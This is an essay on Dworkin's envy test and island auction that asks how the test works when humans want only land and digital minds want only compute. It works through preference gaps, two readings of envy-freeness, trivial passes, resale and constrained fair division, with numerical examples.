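# The envy test between humans and digital minds that cannot use or judge each other's resources

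## The envy test and the auction behind it

The envy test is a criterion for an equal division of resources. A division passes if nobody, judging by their own tastes and plans, would rather have someone else's share than their own. A division that gives a farmer and a poet very different things can therefore pass, provided neither prefers the other's share. Economists call this envy-freeness, or no-envy. Philosophers mostly know it through the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who built a theory of economic justice around it in the second part of his essay "What is Equality?" (1981).

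In the envy test, a *bundle* is everything one party receives in a division. *The Resources of Liberal Equality* (Clayton, 2000) gives wealth, land, occupation and material goods as examples of what Dworkin has in mind. A person's health and talents are not part of the bundle, and Dworkin deals with them by other means. *Envy* means preferring another's bundle to one's own, by one's own values, regardless of how one feels. Someone who would calmly swap farms with a neighbour therefore envies the neighbour in this sense. Resenting the neighbour's success doesn't count as envy if one wouldn't take the farm.

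Write x_i for the bundle of party i, and read the sign ≽_i as "is at least as good as, in i's own judgement". A division passes the envy test when

x_i ≽_i x_j, for every pair of parties i and j.

The small i on the sign means that each comparison uses one party's own ranking, so nobody has to work out whether a hectare does more good for one person than for another. The formula also doesn't measure how big a bundle is. It uses "at least as good as" where the everyday version uses "nobody prefers", but the two are equivalent for people who can rank any two bundles.

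### From Foley and Varian to Dworkin

The economist Duncan Foley proposed the criterion in 1967, in a study of public spending. He wanted a better standard of equity than equal after-tax income, which is a poor guide when people differ in their needs, in how they value leisure, and in the public services around them. He wanted the comparison to cover whole lifetimes, so that a person who spends early doesn't count as envying the later comfort of a person who saved. He warned that when tastes differ greatly, a very wide range of allocations will pass, and the criterion adds little to the analysis.

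*Equity, envy, and efficiency* (Varian, 1974) defines an allocation as fair if nobody envies anybody else and it is efficient, meaning that no reallocation could make one person better off without making another worse off. Efficiency matters because the no-envy condition is easy to meet. If everyone gets an identical share of every good, nobody envies anyone, though they may all want to trade.

Dworkin's ideal of equality relies heavily on this work, as the *Editors' Note* to Varian's later essay, *Dworkin on Equality of Resources* (1985), points out. In the essay, Varian observes that economists had already examined many of Dworkin's ideas, but had written about them for other economists. Dworkin applied the criterion to the broader question of what it would mean for a society to devote an equal share of its resources to each member's life. He took the envy test as the first condition any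 answer must satisfy. He held that a division is not equal if, at the end of it, "any immigrant would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to his own bundle" (quoted in Brown 2010, *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*).

### The island auction

The immigrants are shipwreck survivors who wash up on an island that nobody owns and agree to divide everything on it equally. Dworkin has them hold an auction because they can't cut each thing into equal parts. A cow can't be divided, and two plots of the same size can have different soil.

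Every survivor gets the same number of clamshells, which nobody wants for their own sake and which serve only as money. An auctioneer lists the things on the island as lots. Anyone who wants to bid for part of a lot can have it split, so a field may become two half-fields, or a field and a stream. The auctioneer then proposes a price for each lot, raising it if more than one person would buy the lot and lowering it if nobody would. The market clears when every lot has exactly one buyer. Even then, the survivors may change their bids or ask for different lots, and the auctioneer starts again. As Williams and Otsuka summarise it in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, the process ends when the market clears and nobody wishes to repeat it.

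An example with two people and two goods shows why this leaves no envy. Ruth and Owen have an island with 24 hectares of pasture and 20 hectares of woodland, and 100 clamshells each. Ruth wants to keep sheep, so whatever the prices, she spends 80 shells on pasture and 20 on woodland. Owen is keener on timber and spends 40 on pasture and 60 on woodland. Together they spend 120 shells on pasture and 80 on woodland, so the market clears at 5 shells a hectare for pasture and 4 for woodland.

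| | Pasture | Woodland | Cost in clamshells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 16 hectares | 5 hectares | 80 + 20 = 100 |
| Owen | 8 hectares | 15 hectares | 40 + 60 = 100 |

Ruth does not envy Owen. His bundle costs 100 shells. She had 100 shells and faced the same prices, so she could have bought it, but she chose something else. For the same reason, Owen does not envy Ruth.

The reasoning doesn't depend on the particular numbers, and it works for any number of people and goods. Let m be the purse that everyone starts with. Party j spent no more than m, so party i could also have afforded x_j at the final prices. Party i chose x_i as the best bundle that m would buy, so i judges x_i to be at least as good as x_j, which is the formula above.

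This result depends on the purses being equal. Suppose Ruth comes ashore with 150 shells and Owen with 50, and each splits the money in the same proportions as before. The market clears again, but now Ruth holds about 20.6 hectares of pasture and Owen about 3.4, while each has 10 hectares of woodland, so Owen would prefer her bundle. Dworkin writes, in a passage that Williams and Otsuka reproduce, that if the immigrants had struggled ashore with different sums in their pockets, the auction would not have avoided envy and would have no appeal as a way of dividing things equally.

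### Opportunity cost and expensive tastes

After the fair auction Ruth has 21 hectares and Owen has 23, but their shares are equal by Dworkin's measure, opportunity cost, which is what others give up because one party holds a resource. Pomona College's *Dworkin’s Auction* (2023) contrasts Dworkin with John Locke, who allowed people to take what they wanted from unowned land only if they left enough, and as good, for everyone else. Dworkin assumes the island's resources are scarce, so whatever Ruth takes is something Owen goes without. The auction measures that loss because, as Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain, the winner of each item has to pay more for it than anyone else would.

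The price of a lot therefore depends on how much *other people* want it. If only one survivor wants it, it will sell for almost nothing, however much it matters to her.

Dworkin argued against equality of welfare, which means making people equally happy or equally successful in getting what they want. His example is Louis, who has cultivated tastes so expensive that he needs more resources than other people to reach the same level of welfare. Equalising welfare would mean giving Louis the extra and leaving everyone else with less. Dworkin thinks this is plainly wrong, because Louis is free to have his tastes but has to accept the lower welfare that results. The envy test leads to the same conclusion. Louis had as much to spend as anyone and doesn't prefer anyone else's bundle, so the division passes even though he is less satisfied than his neighbours. The auction also shows people the prices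 before they settle on the lives they want, whereas under equality of welfare they choose without knowing how much their choices will take from others.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose objection Clayton sets out, thinks the Louis example shows less than this. In his view, we refuse to compensate Louis because Louis *chose* his tastes. Cohen would compensate Paul, who can't help loving photography, which is expensive, while Fred happens to love fishing, which is cheap. Dworkin replies that how someone came by a taste is a separate question from who should bear its cost. The dispute continues, and it matters for any party that needs something expensive and never chose to need it.

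### What a pass leaves open

Dworkin says that a division is unequal if anyone envies someone else's share, but not that it is equal if nobody does. Clayton explicitly calls the test a necessary but not sufficient condition of equality. Dworkin knew that an arbitrary division could pass the test. For example, a divider could trade everything on the island for plovers' eggs and claret and share those out evenly. Dworkin relied on the auction to remove the arbitrariness.

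Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, argues that the auction and the envy test have no conceptual connection, and that Dworkin only made it seem as if they did. Heath adds that Dworkin failed to see how idealised the conditions must be for his results to hold, and so drew pro-market practical conclusions that don't follow.

Ruth and Owen can show what is right in this. If each of them gets 12 hectares of pasture and 10 of woodland, their bundles are identical and neither envies the other, without any auction. More awkwardly for Dworkin, some auctions with *unequal* budgets also pass the envy test. Owen's spending habits fit a ranking that scores a bundle of *a* hectares of pasture and *b* hectares of woodland at a^0.4 × b^0.6. If Ruth starts with 110 clamshells and Owen with 90, she ends up with about 17.0 hectares of pasture and 5.8 of woodland, and he ends up with about 7.0 and 14.2. Owen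 scores his own bundle at 10.7 and hers at 8.9, so he doesn't envy her. Ruth doesn't envy him either, since she could have afforded his bundle. The division therefore passes, even though Ruth had over a fifth more to spend than Owen.

The proof from equal purses still holds, but only in one direction. An auction with equal purses rules out envy if the bidders know what they are buying, can rank what is on offer, and all face the same prices. Heath is right that the absence of envy doesn't show that the purses were equal, or that there were any, but his phrase "no conceptual connection" seems a little strong, because equal purses do guarantee the absence of envy under these conditions. *Reformulating Equality of Resources* attributes much of the confusion to Dworkin's own imprecision, including about which kind of preferences the test should use.

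The example also puts numbers on Foley's warning. When Ruth has 110 shells and Owen has 90, he doesn't envy her. At 120 to 80 he does, but only slightly, scoring his own bundle at 9.7 and hers at 9.9. If they had the same tastes, he would have envied her even at 101 to 99, because she could have bought a little more of everything he wanted. The division can be unequal without causing envy because their tastes differ, and Ruth spends much of her extra money on pasture, which Owen values less than she does.

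### Digital minds

Ruth and Owen want different amounts of each good, but both can use both goods. A human and a digital mind might differ far more. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers, such as an AI system or a detailed simulation of a human brain. It needs computing capacity, or compute, to run. Whether any AI system has interests that count morally is unsettled, and researchers disagree about whether such systems could be conscious and whether consciousness is what matters. The argument here assumes that some digital minds do have such interests and therefore have a claim to a share of resources alongside humans.

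Suppose humans get land, digital minds get compute, and neither kind has any use for what the other gets. No human wants a digital mind's bundle and no digital mind wants a human's, so the division passes the envy test between the two kinds. It still passes if we cut the digital minds' compute until they can run for only one hour a year and leave the humans with a continent, because the digital minds still have no use for land. Owen began to object somewhere between 110 and 120 shells, but here it is hard to see where an objection would ever come from.

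Ruth and Owen each knew roughly what it would be like to have the other's farm. But a human has very little idea what it is like to live on a large or small amount of compute, and a digital mind may know just as little about having land. When a human reports no wish to swap, she may have weighed the other bundle and found it worse, or she may have been unable to weigh it at all. Under Dworkin's wording, a division fails only if somebody would *prefer* another's bundle, so it passes in both cases. The puzzle is how much a pass should count for in each case.

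## Having no use for a bundle and being unable to judge it

A retired teacher who wants a house, a vegetable patch and frequent visits from her grandchildren has no use for a rack of processors, but she can still judge its value. If she could neither sell nor rent out the rack, she would consider her house alone and her house plus the rack equally good, and a thousand such racks would make no difference. If x is any bundle of things she wants and c is any amount of compute, she ranks x and x + c equally, so compute has a definite value of zero for her.

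Suppose a digital mind is choosing between more compute and a garden. It could watch the garden through cameras and tend it with a robot, but it has never had anything of the kind and can't tell whether the garden would come to matter to it more or less than the extra compute. If it had concluded that the garden was worth nothing to it, the choice would be easy, because it would choose the bundle with more compute.

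The teacher's case also differs from one where comparison makes no sense. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) gives the example of comparing the number five with a Mozart concerto for beauty of sound. She calls the pair noncomparable because numbers don't have a sound. But it makes sense to ask how well a rack of processors would serve the teacher's plans, even though it wouldn't serve them at all.

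### Two readings of the test

Dworkin's wording and the economists' formula treat the teacher alike, but they can treat the digital mind differently. Call Dworkin's wording Reading A and the formula Reading B:

- **Reading A:** nobody strictly prefers another party's bundle to their own.
- **Reading B:** everybody judges their own bundle to be at least as good as every other party's.

The *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) give Reading A in prose and Reading B as a formula, and treat them as one definition. This causes no problem in the notes, because they assume that each party can assign a number to every bundle, and one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other.

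Party i strictly prefers bundle x_j to bundle x_i when i finds x_j at least as good as x_i (x_j ≽_i x_i) but does not find x_i at least as good as x_j. A party's preferences are complete when, for any two bundles, the party finds one at least as good as the other.

*Reading B implies Reading A.* If x_i ≽_i x_j is true, party i can't strictly prefer x_j, because strictly preferring x_j would require that statement to be false. This step doesn't need completeness.

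*Reading A implies Reading B if preferences are complete.* Suppose party i doesn't strictly prefer x_j to x_i. Then either x_i ≽_i x_j, which is what Reading B requires, or x_j ≽_i x_i is false. In the second case, completeness implies that x_i ≽_i x_j.

Without completeness, both statements can be false. The party then has a *preference gap*, meaning it neither ranks one bundle above the other nor regards them as equally good. In that case, a division passes Reading A because the party has no strict preference, but fails Reading B because the party doesn't find its own bundle at least as good as the other.

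### Telling a gap from a tie

Someone who says "I don't prefer either" might mean that the two bundles are equally good or that she can't rank them. Only a judgment that they are equally good passes Reading B.

Philosophers use the *small-improvement argument* to separate the two. A well-known version comes from Joseph Raz and is retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

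Ruth Chang, who gave the argument its name, sets out the steps in *Hard Choices* with a choice of dessert:

1. Having tasted both, you find that neither the apple pie nor the lemon sorbet tastes better to you.
2. The pie tastes better with whipped cream than without.
3. The pie with cream still doesn't taste better to you than the sorbet.
4. So the plain pie and the sorbet weren't equally tasty. If they had been, anything tastier than the pie would also have been tastier than the sorbet.

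The improvement has to be large enough to notice. If one dollop of cream falls within your margin of error, Chang suggests adding a second dollop and some cinnamon.

The same procedure works on a digital mind, and it doesn't require understanding what that mind's life is like. Suppose the mind has no preference between 10 units of compute and a bundle of 5 units plus a garden. We then raise the 10 units to 11 and ask again. If the bundles were tied before, it must now prefer the 11 units, so if it still has no preference, they were not tied. The teacher, by contrast, is indifferent between her house and her house plus processors, but if the house without processors gets a better kitchen, she will choose it at once.

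### Telling a gap from ignorance

The small-improvement argument has a limit, because missing information can produce the same pattern of answers as the dessert case. Someone shown two closed boxes won't prefer either. If we tape a coin to one, she may still not know which is better, though she might easily rank them once she opens them.

Chang replies that this explanation doesn't work for some choices. You have tasted both desserts, and the only question is which tastes better to you now. She thinks you have authority over that question, apart from a margin of error, so there is no hidden fact for you to be ignorant of. She makes the same point about a more serious choice, between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, when all that matters is which you find more painful.

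This answer works well for desserts but only partly for the garden. The digital mind has never had a garden, so its inability to rank one is closer to that of the person with the closed boxes. When humans and digital minds fail to rank each other's resources, ignorance is therefore the first explanation to rule out, and the small-improvement argument can't rule it out alone.

Philosophers also disagree about whether genuine gaps exist. Epistemicists, among whom Chang counts Donald Regan, hold that one option must be better or the two must be equal, even if nobody can find out which. If so, Readings A and B always agree, although the parties may not know the verdict. John Broome attributes hard comparisons to vagueness. There may be no fact about whether the garden is better than 5 units of compute, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On either reading,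 it can then be indeterminate whether a division passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Broome's case against gaps depends on a controversial principle to which critics have found many counterexamples.

For incomparabilists such as Raz, the gap is real, and the two readings can give different verdicts. Chang thinks options can be *on a par*, a fourth way of comparing them alongside better, worse and equal. She might say this of Mozart and Michelangelo as creative artists. A division fails Reading B, taken literally, if a party finds its bundle on a par with somebody else's. One could loosen the reading to "at least as good, or on a par". A party that had compared the bundles thoroughly and found them on a par would then pass, while a party that couldn't compare them at all would still fail. The looser reading is attractive if parity exists, but telling the two parties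 apart in practice would be hard.

### Possible and necessary envy-freeness

Computer scientists have a more practical reason for working on incomplete rankings. Complete ones are too long to write down, since 20 indivisible goods can form over a million bundles. In *Fair Division under Ordinal Preferences*, Bouveret, Endriss and Lang have each party rank only the single goods. From this they work out which bundles the party must prefer to which others, and they leave the other comparisons open. They assume that each party has a complete ranking, though they allow that the party may not fully know it.

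A division is *possibly envy-free* if, for each party, at least one way of completing its ranking leaves that party without envy. It is *necessarily envy-free* if every way of completing the rankings leaves every party without envy.

In their example, Ann and Ben divide four goods. Ann ranks a lamp first, then a kettle, a rug and a mug, and Ben ranks them in the opposite order. Ann takes the lamp and the mug, and Ben takes the kettle and the rug. If the goods are worth 10, 4, 3 and 1 to Ann, her pair is worth 11 and his is worth 7, so she doesn't envy him. If they are worth 5, 4, 3 and 1, her pair is worth 6 and his is still worth 7, so she envies him. Both sets of values fit her ranking, and Ben's ranking also leaves open whether he envies her, so the division is possibly but not necessarily envy-free. If Ann takes the lamp and the kettle instead, each of them has their two favourite goods,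 and the division is necessarily envy-free.

Bouveret and colleagues prove that these two standards match the two readings. A division is possibly envy-free exactly when no party's partial ranking puts another's bundle above its own, which is Reading A. It is necessarily envy-free exactly when every party's partial ranking puts its own bundle above the others, which is Reading B apart from ties, which their model excludes. The harder half of the proof shows that if a division passes Reading A, the partial rankings can always be completed without creating envy. To complete them, they move each party's own bundle above every bundle that the party doesn't already rank higher, and they show that this never produces a circular ranking.

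The garden gives a simple numerical case. A digital mind holds 10 units of compute, and a neighbour holds 5 units plus a garden. Let g be what the garden is worth to the digital mind, measured in units of compute. It doesn't envy the neighbour if

10 ≥ 5 + g, which means g ≤ 5.

If the mind knows only that g lies between 0 and 8, the division is possibly but not necessarily envy-free. A narrower range may be enough for a firmer verdict, even without an exact figure.

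| What the digital mind can say about g | Reading A (possible) | Reading B (necessary) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0, because it has no use for a garden | passes | passes |
| Between 0 and 4 | passes | passes |
| Between 0 and 8 | passes | fails |
| Between 6 and 8 | fails | fails |

The range from 0 to 8 also produces the pattern of the small-improvement argument. The neighbour's bundle could be worth anything from 5 to 13 units, so raising the digital mind's 10 units to 11 doesn't settle the comparison. More generally, suppose the digital mind holds c units and knows only that g lies between a low and a high value. The division passes Reading A if c is more than 5 plus the low value, and Reading B if c is at least 5 plus the high value. With g between 0 and 8, Reading A requires more than 5 units and Reading B requires at least 13.

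If the uncertainty comes from ignorance, one can also assign a probability to passing the test. Aziz, Iliffe and colleagues (2023), in *Envy-free House Allocation under Uncertain Preferences*, look for the allocation most likely to be envy-free. If every value of g from 0 to 8 is equally likely, the chance that the digital mind doesn't envy its neighbour is 5 in 8. At a genuine gap, this figure would mean little because g would have no true value.

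### When every value of the garden produces envy

With three or more parties, a division can pass under Reading A when it probably shouldn't. Suppose the digital mind now holds 10 units of compute and one garden. One neighbour holds 5 units and two gardens, and another holds 17 units and no garden. Each garden is worth g to the digital mind, again between 0 and 8.

The digital mind doesn't envy the neighbour with two gardens if 10 + g ≥ 5 + 2g, so g must be at most 5. It doesn't envy the neighbour with 17 units if 10 + g ≥ 17, so g must be at least 7. No value of g meets both conditions, so whatever a garden is worth to the digital mind, it would rather have somebody else's bundle. Yet the division passes Reading A, because neither neighbour's bundle is better for *every* value of g.

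*Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) contains an example of the same problem. One party holds one each of goods A, B, C and D, and likes them in that order. A second party holds three As and a third holds five Bs. The first party's ranking doesn't imply that it prefers either of the other bundles to its own. But it must envy at least one of them, because it would have to value an A at less than one and a half Bs to avoid envying the three As, and at more than two Bs to avoid envying the five Bs.

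This doesn't contradict the equivalence that Bouveret and colleagues proved. They accept any complete ranking that respects the partial one, including rankings in which a garden's worth changes from one comparison to the next. If a bundle's worth has to be the sum of its parts' worth, as in the garden example, possible envy-freeness is stricter than Reading A. Aziz and colleagues prove that the difference disappears when there are only two parties. A defender of Reading A should therefore add that a single completion of a party's ranking has to leave that party without envy in every comparison.

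### What a party's values imply

Some gaps may exist only because a party hasn't thought about the question or doesn't know enough to answer it. On one view, the envy test should follow what a party's values imply about the bundles rather than what the party happens to judge. A digital mind that cares only about proving theorems and has never considered gardens has no opinion about the neighbour's garden. But its values imply that g is 0, because it has no more use for a garden than the teacher has for processors. It would agree if somebody explained what a garden was.

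This view removes many of the gaps between humans and digital minds, because ranking a resource only requires knowing what one could do with it oneself. The teacher can't imagine what it is like for a digital mind to run on a large amount of compute, but she doesn't need to, because Dworkin's test compares bundles of external goods. If she had the processors, she would still have her own body and plans, and would gain little besides heat. She would have to judge the digital mind's life from the inside only if the test swapped whole lives instead of bundles.

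Information will close other gaps. A digital mind that wants to study insects may not know how much it would learn from a garden, but a month's trial could narrow its estimate from 0–8 to 2–4. The division would then pass the test on both readings.

Gaps are most likely to survive when a digital mind's values bear on the garden but are too open to settle its worth. It might care about beauty, or about having something to look after. Even if it knew every relevant fact about the garden and the extra compute, it might be unable to rank them, as in Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist. A trial may not help, since it can change the values it was supposed to reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this effect in careers, where choosing one can deepen a person's appreciation of it. If the digital mind comes to value the garden at 7 units after a year of tending it,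 that doesn't show the garden was worth 7 units to it on the day of the division.

Humans should have few remaining gaps in judging raw compute, because most human plans have no use for compute that one can't sell, rent out or use through a machine. Digital minds may have more gaps, particularly those that learned from human writing and so picked up human ideas about land and gardens without having the bodies those ideas assume.

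Letting anyone else say what a party's values imply is dangerous. Clayton finds the envy test attractive partly because it respects people's different goals, and an official who overrules a party's own report could undermine that respect. Chang's point about authority suggests that other people can correct a digital mind about what a garden would do for it, since that is a matter of fact, but have no standing to correct it about how much those effects should count, even if they think its values are mistaken.

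The view also needs an exception. According to Wlodek Rabinowicz, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two things are on a par when it is rational to prefer either one. Suppose a fully informed digital mind may rationally prefer either bundle, and in fact prefers its neighbour's. Its values don't imply that preference, so under a strict version of the view it wouldn't count. But the digital mind wants what its neighbour has, and it isn't making a mistake. The test should therefore use a party's actual judgements unless they are missing or rest on an error, in which case it should use the implied ones.

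### Which reading to adopt

Reading A fits Dworkin's theory better, mainly because his auction still works under it. The proof that equal purses prevent envy assumed that each bidder picks the best bundle the purse will buy, but a bidder with preference gaps may have no best bundle. Such a bidder can still do what the economist Amartya Sen calls *maximising*, which means choosing an option when no alternative is better. Sen distinguishes this from *optimising*, which means choosing an option at least as good as every alternative. If party i maximised by choosing x_i and could have afforded x_j, then i doesn't strictly prefer x_j, so the division passes Reading A, though it may fail Reading B.

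Reading B also gives odd results as a condition of equality. If a party can't rank two bundles, the division fails when it holds one and its neighbour holds the other, and still fails if they swap. Identical bundles would always pass, but half the processors would then sit unused with the teacher. A party can also gain under Reading B by claiming to be more uncertain. With g between 0 and 8, the digital mind needs 13 units of compute before the division passes. If it claimed that the garden might be worth as much as 20, it would need 25, and the extra units would have to come from somebody else.

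Reading A has the opposite fault, which may be more serious for digital minds. The less a party can judge, the less it needs to hold for the division to pass. With g between 0 and 8, the division passes as long as the digital mind has more than 5 units. If it learned that the garden was worth at least 4 units to it, it would need more than 9. People who wanted to keep its share small would therefore have a reason to keep it from learning the garden's value.

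A defender of the test should probably accept Reading A, apply it to what the parties' values imply, and require a single consistent way of completing each party's ranking. A pass at a gap then shows only that nobody has a definite complaint. To show that the parties are content with their shares, the defender would need a pass on Reading B. The defender must also give the parties a fair chance to learn what the other bundles would do for them, because otherwise some divisions will pass only because the parties lack information.

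The teacher ranks the processors without hesitation, so switching to Reading B would not change her result. She passes the envy test however many processors the digital minds have.

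## Why the test passes when humans want only land and digital minds only compute

If digital minds have no use for land, just as the retired teacher has no use for processors, then humans and digital minds cannot envy each other.

Suppose 100 humans and 900 digital minds arrive on an island with 1,000 hectares of equally good land and 9,000 units of compute. The humans want only land, the digital minds want only compute, and nobody can turn one into the other. Everyone gets 100 clamshells to spend. The humans spend a total of 10,000 shells on land, so a hectare costs 10 shells. The digital minds spend a total of 90,000 shells on compute, so a unit also costs 10 shells. Each human ends up with 10 hectares and each digital mind with 10 units.

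### The proof

The proof has three premises:

1. Humans rank bundles by land alone, and more is better.
2. Digital minds rank bundles by compute alone, and more is better.
3. No human holds compute, and no digital mind holds land.

Premises 1 and 2 describe *disjoint uses*, the case in which no good is useful to both kinds of mind. A human holds *l* hectares of land and a digital mind holds *c* units of compute, where *l* and *c* can each be zero or more. If the human took the digital mind's bundle, she would have no land, so she finds her own bundle at least as good. If the digital mind took her bundle, it would have no compute, so it also finds its own at least as good. Therefore, neither envies the other.

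The argument works for every value of *l* and *c*, so this is a *trivial pass*, one that would occur however much or little each side held. The test passes on both Reading A and Reading B because everyone here can rank any two bundles.

If we cut the compute from 9,000 units to 90, each digital mind gets 0.1 units and the division still passes. It passes even with no compute, when each human has 10 hectares and each digital mind has nothing. A digital mind regards 10 hectares as no better than nothing, and the test fails only if someone prefers another's share to their own.

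This last division does fail a simpler test that economists use, which requires that nobody have at least as much of every good as somebody else and more of at least one. *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson 2007), a survey of the field, calls this no-domination. A division without envy usually satisfies no-domination too, but that inference assumes that everyone wants more of every good, and digital minds don't want more land. No-domination still gives digital minds little protection, because a division satisfies it even if all 900 of them share a single unit of compute, since each then has more compute than any human.

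A human who has less land than another envies her, and a digital mind that has less compute than another envies it. Under the three premises, a division is therefore free of envy exactly when all humans have the same amount of land and all digital minds have the same amount of compute. The amount per human can be anywhere from 0 to 10 hectares, and the amount per digital mind can independently be anywhere from 0 to 10 units.

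Premise 3 matters more than it may seem. Suppose that digital minds can hold land they have no use for, that humans can hold compute, and that every hectare and every unit must be held by someone. A human would envy any digital mind that had more land, so each human must have at least the island-wide average of 1 hectare. By the same reasoning, each digital mind must have at least 9 units of compute. These minimums are not trivial, but a division that gives humans only 1 hectare each leaves digital minds holding 900 idle hectares.

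### Why the purses stop mattering

The auction still clears if the compute is cut to 90 units. The digital minds still have 90,000 shells to spend, so the price rises to 1,000 shells a unit, and each of them spends its 100 shells on 0.1 units. Everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so 0.1 units of compute and 10 hectares of land are equal shares when measured by price.

This result doesn't require equal budgets. If each digital mind has 1 shell instead of 100, the price of compute falls by a factor of 100 and everyone gets the same bundle as before.

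| | Price of a hectare | Price of a unit | Each human gets | Each digital mind gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 units, 100 shells each | 10 | 10 | 10 hectares | 10 units |
| 90 units, 100 shells each | 10 | 1,000 | 10 hectares | 0.1 units |
| 9,000 units, 1 shell per digital mind | 10 | 0.1 | 10 hectares | 10 units |

A human with *m* of the *M* shells held by all humans gets *m*/*M* of the land. The digital minds' shells don't affect this share, because humans bid only for land and digital minds only for compute. Humans with fewer shells still envy humans with more, since they all want land.

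This also undermines the comparison by price. Dworkin measures a person's share by what others give up for it, but the price of land reflects only what other humans give up, and the price of compute reflects only what other digital minds give up. In the third row of the table, a human's bundle costs a hundred times as much as a digital mind's, even though both bundles are the same as in the first row.

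In some large populations, we can infer from the absence of envy that purses are equal. Thomson reports a theorem that Varian proved in 1976 about a continuum of people whose tastes vary smoothly from one to the next. If a division is efficient and free of envy, and the bundles also vary smoothly, then equal purses would have produced it. Roughly, everyone has neighbours with almost the same tastes. If one neighbour had a slightly larger purse, she would have a bundle that both considered slightly better, and the other would envy her. Purses must therefore be equal between neighbours, and so across the whole population.

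No such series of neighbours connects the humans on the island to the digital minds, because nobody wants mostly land and a little compute, or half of each. Larger numbers wouldn't help. Thomson points out that copying everyone in an economy many times can preserve an efficient, envy-free division that equal purses would not have produced. With 100 million humans and 900 million digital minds, the size of one kind's purses would still have no bearing on the size of the other's.

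### Discarded compute and scarce compute

The envy test passes a division that gives the digital minds 90 units of compute, whether the island has only 90 units or has 9,000 and somebody has locked the other 8,910 away.

Varian's definition of fairness requires efficiency as well as the absence of envy, so it rules out leaving the 8,910 units of compute locked up. Unlocking them would make every digital mind better off and no human worse off. Only one division of the original island meets both requirements. Efficiency requires all the land to go to humans and all the compute to digital minds, and the absence of envy then requires equal shares within each kind, so each human gets 10 units of land and each digital mind gets 10 units of compute.

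But if the island never had more than 90 units of compute, giving each digital mind 0.1 is efficient as well as free of envy. A ban on waste protects digital minds from people who destroy compute or leave it idle, but not from people who decided earlier not to build it.

### A good that both kinds want

Suppose the island also has 1,000 units of electricity. Humans use it to heat their houses. Each digital mind uses it to run a small processor of its own, which, like a human body, isn't up for division. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a human values a unit of electricity as much as a hectare, that a digital mind values it as much as a unit of compute, and that these values can be added together.

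If the humans take all the electricity, each of them has 10 units, and a digital mind's amount of compute now affects whether it envies a human. With 10 units of compute, it is indifferent between its own bundle and a human's, so the division barely passes. If its compute falls to 0.1 units, it prefers the human's bundle and the division fails.

A shared good such as electricity can prevent a very unequal division of that good, but it does much less about the goods that only one kind wants. A digital mind envies a human only if the human has more electricity than the digital mind has electricity and compute combined. If everybody gets 1 unit of electricity, a digital mind with 0.1 units of compute values its own bundle at 1.1 and a human's at 1. The division therefore passes, even though the digital minds have lost 99% of their compute.

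Purses also matter again. When there are 90 units of compute and each digital mind has 100 shells, the digital minds outbid the humans for electricity. Compute and electricity both sell for about 83 shells a unit, and land sells for 10 shells a hectare. Each digital mind gets 0.1 units of compute and 1.11 of electricity, the humans buy only land, and nobody envies anybody. If each digital mind has 1 shell instead, all three goods sell for about 5.2 shells. Each human then gets 10 hectares and 9.17 units of electricity, while each digital mind gets 0.1 units of compute and 0.09 of electricity, so every digital mind envies every human. Equal purses rule this out by the same argument that worked for Ruth and Owen, which *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017) gives in one line.

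However, a shared good makes no difference if it is useful only together with something else. If the digital minds didn't have processors of their own, electricity would be worthless to them without compute. A human's bundle contains no compute, so no digital mind would want it, no matter how much electricity it included.

### Resale

A digital mind that has no use for land might still want some to sell. On the island as first described, it could not profit from this, because only humans want land and they have nothing a digital mind wants in return. Even the clamshells are worthless once the auction is over. To profit from resale, the digital mind would need either a good that both kinds accept as payment or a buyer from outside the island.

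Suppose a trading ship stops at the island and exchanges one hectare for one unit of compute, in either direction. A digital mind could then trade a human's 10 hectares for 10 units of compute, and a human could trade a digital mind's compute for the same number of hectares. If the digital minds have fewer than 10 units each, they envy the humans. If they have more, the humans envy them. The test now passes only if each digital mind has exactly 10 units, whereas without the ship it passed with any amount.

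Trading usually costs something. If the ship keeps a fraction *f* of whatever changes hands, a digital mind with *c* units doesn't envy a human with 10 hectares as long as

c ≥ 10 × (1 − f),

and the human doesn't envy the digital mind as long as

10 ≥ c × (1 − f).

| Lost in trading | Compute per digital mind that passes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | exactly 10 units |
| 20% | 8 to 12.5 units |
| 90% | 1 to 100 units |
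| 99% | 0.1 to 1,000 units |
| Everything | any amount |

The trivial pass is the last row of the table. A bundle of 0.1 units of compute passes alongside one of 10 hectares only if trading destroys at least 99% of what anybody sells. The result depends heavily on the absence of a market. If humans and digital minds could sell what they didn't need with only a modest loss, the envy test would come close to requiring bundles of equal market value, even if their needs were completely different.

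### Feasible envy-freeness

So far the digital minds have had no land because they don't want any, but a law could also forbid them to hold it. Computer scientists have adapted the envy test to divisions in which each party may hold only certain bundles.

*On Fair Division under Heterogeneous Matroid Constraints* (Dror, Feldman and Segal-Halevi, 2020) gives an example in which Alice and Bob share eight identical items, but Alice can hold at most three and Bob at most five. The only way to hand out all eight is to give Alice three and Bob five. Alice would rather have five items than three, so under the ordinary test she envies Bob. Dror and colleagues think this envy isn't justified, because she couldn't hold five items. They compare her bundle with the best part of Bob's that she could hold, which is three items, and find no envy.

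Barman, Caragiannis and Shyam (2026) motivate the change in *Existence and Computation of Fair Allocations under Constraints* with a more extreme case, in which one party can't receive anything and another can. Under the ordinary test, the only fair division gives nothing to either party, because the first would envy whatever the second received. It would be unreasonable to deprive the second party because of that envy.

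Their definition compares a party's bundle with every part of another's bundle that the party may hold. It makes the same comparison with the goods that nobody received, which researchers in this field call the *charity*. A division is *feasibly envy-free* if

x_i ≽_i y, for every party i and every bundle y that i may hold and that is part of either another party's bundle or the charity.

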